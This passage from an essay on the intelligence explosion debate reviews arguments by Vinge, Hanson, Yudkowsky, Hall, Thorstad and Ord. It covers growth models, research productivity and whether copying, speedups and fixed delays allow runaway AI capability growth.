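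Vinge answered that his basic claim was only that a few more years of progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that we would find the progress that followed harder to understand than past advances. He said it might come abruptly or gradually. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge would neither elaborate on nor defend his dramatic opinions about speed.

In his one comment that bears directly on individuals, Vinge wrote that human minds copied into computers and run faster "would not become much greater within themselves". They would look superhuman to outsiders, but even immortality would leave them within "the compass of the original blueprint". He thus believed that a person with unlimited time would still have limited abilities.

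Hanson called Yudkowsky's series the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he wasn't sure whose computing power was supposed to set the doubling time. If it was all of humanity's, the doubling time should have fallen as the population tripled after 1930, and it had not. If it was only computer researchers', the doubling time should have fallen as their numbers grew. Hanson did not expect doubling the number of researchers next year to halve the doubling time.

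He was probably right about that, but in the series researchers become faster, not more numerous. Two people working on the same chip may duplicate work or wait for each other's results. One person who thinks twice as fast avoids both problems, though she still has to wait for the factory.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He said nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He called the series a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and greater intelligence. This makes it hard to know how much the series supports. If the real case for rapid growth rests on those factors, they need their own argument, and he admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology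 and quantum computing. He was confident mainly because he thought he could personally build a superhuman AI within five years, given enough computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Sullivan pointed out that engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, so their minds were already enhanced. He expected the next step to help too, but could not see why growth would become "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

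### Speed, copies and rewriting

Advocates generally answer the case for a ceiling by arguing that people can speed up, copy and rewrite a machine. A program that runs 100 times as fast as a person does 16,800 hours of thinking in a 168-hour week. Copying also adds hours and, as Hanson had pointed out in 1996, saves the cost of educating each new mind. Rewriting might change the fixed part, as if the translator in the earlier example could redesign the way she reads.

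Engineers can already speed up and copy programs. Rewriting is less certain, because a program that can change its own code may not be able to find useful changes, as Lenat discovered with Eurisko.

Copying alone can turn slow growth into an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and is less than 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent *β* is greater than 0 because new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If the number of researchers stays constant, growth is slower than exponential.

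Now suppose that the researchers are programs and that *A* is how efficiently they run. When a program needs half as much computing power, the same computers can run twice as many copies. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, which gives

d*A*/d*t* = constant × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is greater than *β*, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. In the following example, *λ* is 0.75, *β* is 0.5, and growth starts at 10 per cent a year in both columns.

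| Years | Constant number of researchers | Researchers multiply with efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 30 | 6.3 | 256 |
| 40 | 9 | Infinite |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both columns. The first column could also describe a person, who can't turn a gain in skill into more copies of herself. Evidence that people face diminishing returns therefore doesn't show that copyable machines would level off. It does suggest that the machines would need a growing number of copies to avoid leveling off, and if *β* were greater than *λ*, even that would not be enough for exponential growth.

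After surveying many such models, Sandberg concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that minds that can be copied cheaply would make extremely rapid growth likely. He drew partly on Hanson, who doubted that a single mind would take off suddenly. In one of Hanson's models, machines that can replace human workers make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as today, doubling in a matter of months. This result doesn't depend on any machine improving itself, because factories can build more machines as soon as there is demand.

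But Sandberg noticed that hardly anyone had modelled how minds would become more intelligent, as opposed to faster or more numerous. He called this perhaps the most important and hardest problem in the field, and the models of copying don't solve it.

### Hall's lone machine

The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall tried to calculate how fast a machine could improve on its own. In a February 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, he estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to AI. He assumed that together they were improving their models at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware. His figures imply a rate of about 0.6 a year, compounded continuously, so each researcher contributes

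0.6 ÷ 30,000 = 0.00002 a year

A lone machine that could do the work of one researcher would improve itself by 0.002 per cent a year. At that rate it would need about 35,000 years to double its ability, and in forty years it would gain less than 0.1 per cent. Hall notes that the same would be true of a single human.

Hall assumed that the machine would have to pay for its power, space and equipment, and could reinvest perhaps a tenth of its resources. Doubling would then take about 350,000 years. He therefore advised it to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. The whole industry works to improve that hardware, so the machine would gain far more by buying it than by working alone. Hall thought it would do no better by waiting until it was clever enough to build its own chips, because even if it got better at building them, so would Intel.

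The exact numbers hardly affect this advice. If the field needed only 300 researchers, a machine that worked on itself full-time would still take about 350 years to double. Hall also assumed that every researcher adds the same amount, although the first few may contribute more than the last few. If progress rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, a single researcher would contribute 0.0035 a year and double in about 200 years. A reader objected that an AI would have a much better memory than a person and be far quicker at arithmetic, but even a machine that did the work of 1,000 researchers would need 35 years to double.

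Hall's figure of 0.002 per cent a year is an estimate of how much one researcher adds to what the field already knows. People can improve faster than that because most personal growth consists of learning what others have found. Someone who takes up programming could double her speed in a few months without discovering anything new. Hall's advice to rely on other people's work applies to her too, but a new computer won't make her read or think faster, whereas the accountant machine thinks faster after each upgrade.

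Many copies produce a very different result. Hall imagined that the 30,000 researchers created a machine able to do their job, made 30,000 copies, resigned, and spent their salaries on renting computers to run the copies. Each year the same money would rent more computing power, and the machines' research would make their programs more efficient at about the same rate. Their combined ability would multiply by about 3.3 a year, and in ten years they would do the work of about 5 billion people.

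Hall's own figures don't support his claim that this is an upper limit. If each researcher contributes 0.00002 a year, then after one year the equivalent of about 100,000 researchers should improve the software at a rate of 2 a year instead of 0.6, so growth would be faster than exponential. It stays exponential in his example only if ideas become harder to find as fast as the researchers multiply. That is an extra assumption, though Hall may have had good reason to expect something like it, since he thought most technologies follow S-curves and that the slowest part of the process would hold back the rest.

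### Whether ideas get harder too fast

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that advocates of the hypothesis have not justified their assumptions about growth. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for them, since an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Many therefore assume growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that even a real period of rapid growth may not last, just as the rapid growth of world population did not.

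His main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into that research.

The semiconductor figure is less damaging to Yudkowsky's series than it looks. At one doubling every two years, computer speed doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. In the series, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. With 14 per cent more work to do at twice the speed, they would need 57 per cent as long for each doubling as for the last. The total time to infinity rises from 4 years to about 4.7.

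An advocate can therefore accept Thorstad's figure and still expect an explosion. But this calculation treats research as pure thinking, although companies also spent heavily on equipment, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a factory. Machines also may not improve as chips do. Growth can fail, as in drug research, where a new heart drug does very little to help anyone discover the next one, so nothing offsets the rising difficulty. The rough estimate by Cunningham and others put today's feedback in AI research below the level needed to sustain itself.

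Thorstad is right that past growth doesn't establish that runaway growth will happen. But his examples can't rule it out either, because they come from research by people, who don't get faster or become easier to copy as their field advances.

### How short the cycle can get

Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity because each doubling takes half as long as the last. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) showed how much this result depends on the shrinking doubling time. Ord treats self-improvement as a series of steps, because an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. The time each step takes is the generation time.

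If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is finite, however large the steps are. To reach infinity, the machines must complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as they do in Yudkowsky's series. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. The steps can be small, as long as they add up to an infinite total.

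Yet growth that reaches infinity can be slower for a long time than growth that never does. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th step takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies ability *A* by 2^*A*. *A* never reaches infinity, but if it starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four steps, which take about two units of time. In another, the *n*th step takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. *A* reaches infinity after about 101 units of time, but at time 90 it is still below 230.

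Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign the software around it in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The table shows what happens to Yudkowsky's series if six months of every doubling go into work that faster thinking can't shorten, such as building a factory.

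| Doubling | Months, if everything speeds up | Months, if six of them are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 6 | 10.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 8.3 |
| Tenth | 0.05 | 6.04 |
| All ten | 48 | 96 |

In the right-hand column, growth is faster than exponential at first, then becomes exponential with a doubling time of six months. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth accelerates as machines take over the research, then becomes a faster exponential, and finally levels off as the machines approach some limit on ability.

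In Hines's model, the fixed part was the six minutes the translator had to spend reading each page, which capped her output at ten pages an hour. Here the machines spend six months on every doubling, however large. This limits how quickly they can grow but not how capable they can become. Anyone who infers a machine's ceiling from a person's has to show that the machine's fixed part takes up time on every piece of work, as reading does.

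Advocates can accept Ord's result and keep most of their position. If the minimum time for a doubling were one week, a year would still allow 52 doublings. *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats better software, better chip technology and greater chip production as separate sources of feedback. Software has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest because companies have to build new factories. Better software and better chip technology together might sustain an explosion even if better software alone could not.

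Some forecasts of rapid progress don't depend on runaway growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if it never improves itself. Ord warns that AI could make its own development dangerously fast by speeding up the present curve tenfold, without changing its shape. A person couldn't achieve a tenfold speedup by working longer, because fitting ten years of 40-hour weeks into one year would take 400 hours a week.
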